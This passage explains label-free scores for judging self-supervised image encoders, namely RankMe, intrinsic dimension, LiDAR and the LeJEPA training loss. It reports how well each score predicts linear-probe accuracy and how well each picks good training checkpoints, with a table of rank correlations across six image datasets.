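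The ranking of models can also depend on the probe. Arputharaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which it sometimes differed between linear probes, fine-tuning and nearest-neighbour classifiers. In their own data, the condition number, which is the ratio of a code's largest to its smallest singular value, correlated with linear-probe accuracy on four of six datasets. Most of those correlations disappeared with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The condition number affects how well the formula above can be solved, so it was mostly predicting the probe's behaviour.

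### Scores that need no labels

*RankMe* estimates how many directions a code uses. It takes the singular values σᵢ of the matrix of codes, which measure the spread along each direction, divides them by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and computes

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

A code that copies the two numbers a and b from the earlier example has spreads of 10 and 1, so their shares are 10/11 and 1/11, which gives a RankMe of 1.36. Rescaling a to a spread of 1 raises RankMe to 2, the maximum for two numbers. If we then replaced b with coin flips, RankMe would still be 2, but a classifier that needed b would be right only half the time. RankMe can reveal that a code has collapsed to a few directions, but not whether those directions are useful.

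Arputharaj and colleagues compared RankMe and six other label-free scores with accuracy across their 260 encoders. Their most reliable predictor was *intrinsic dimension*, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe where the codes lie, even on a curved surface. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a code to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, the estimate for N codes is N / Σ log(r₂/r₁). A lower value is supposed to be better, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, while for RankMe it would be +1. These are the rank correlations with linear-probe accuracy:

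| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe divided by code length | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | +0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | +0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | +0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | +0.46 | +0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | +0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

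RankMe was a weak to moderate predictor of downstream accuracy, and it lost most of its predictive value when divided by the code's length. It probably worked partly because longer codes allow a higher RankMe and tend to come from stronger encoders. Intrinsic dimension worked best for recognising objects and much less well for scenes and satellite images. The ImageNet figures should be read with caution because most of the encoders' training data included ImageNet. The original version of RankMe also used the output of a small extra network that developers discard after training, so that output is rarely available for published encoders.

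LiDAR similarly counts directions, but uses differences between groups of inputs after discounting the variation within each group. A group is usually several altered views of one image, so LiDAR should ignore directions that only record the alteration. The *LiDAR* paper presents the method as better than RankMe at finding the best point in a training run.

Kakati's synthetic test gave a less favourable result. RankMe rose while the encoders were losing the factors. In the declining runs, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe always came after the decline had started, and the checkpoint chosen by LiDAR did so in all but one run. The median loss in R² compared with the best checkpoint was 0.21 for either method, the same as for taking the last checkpoint. Of 11 label-free scores, eight were better for the declining runs than for the healthy ones at every checkpoint after the decline began.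 Kakati also tried statistical alarms for sudden changes, but the best combinations of score and alarm caught only nine of 26 declines in time.

The *LeJEPA training loss* has the strongest reported results. Balestriero and LeCun found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between the loss and linear-probe accuracy, across several architectures and datasets and many settings of the learning rate, training length and λ, the weight that balances the loss's two terms. Dividing the loss by λ to the power 0.4 raised the correlation to nearly 0.99. They chose that exponent because it gave the best fit, so a fair test would apply it to new models. The loss can only compare encoders trained with LeJEPA, so it can't be used to compare autoencoders.

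In Kakati's runs, choosing checkpoints by the LeJEPA loss lowered R² by a median of 0.21. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Balestriero and LeCun's result, because they compared different training configurations, while Kakati followed single runs over time, with small encoders and a reduced recipe. When Kakati raised the weight of the bell-curve term to the recommended value, R² declined in only three of ten runs, although the loss kept falling in those three too. A developer could reasonably use the loss to compare LeJEPA configurations, but should probably use a small labelled probe to decide when to stop training.
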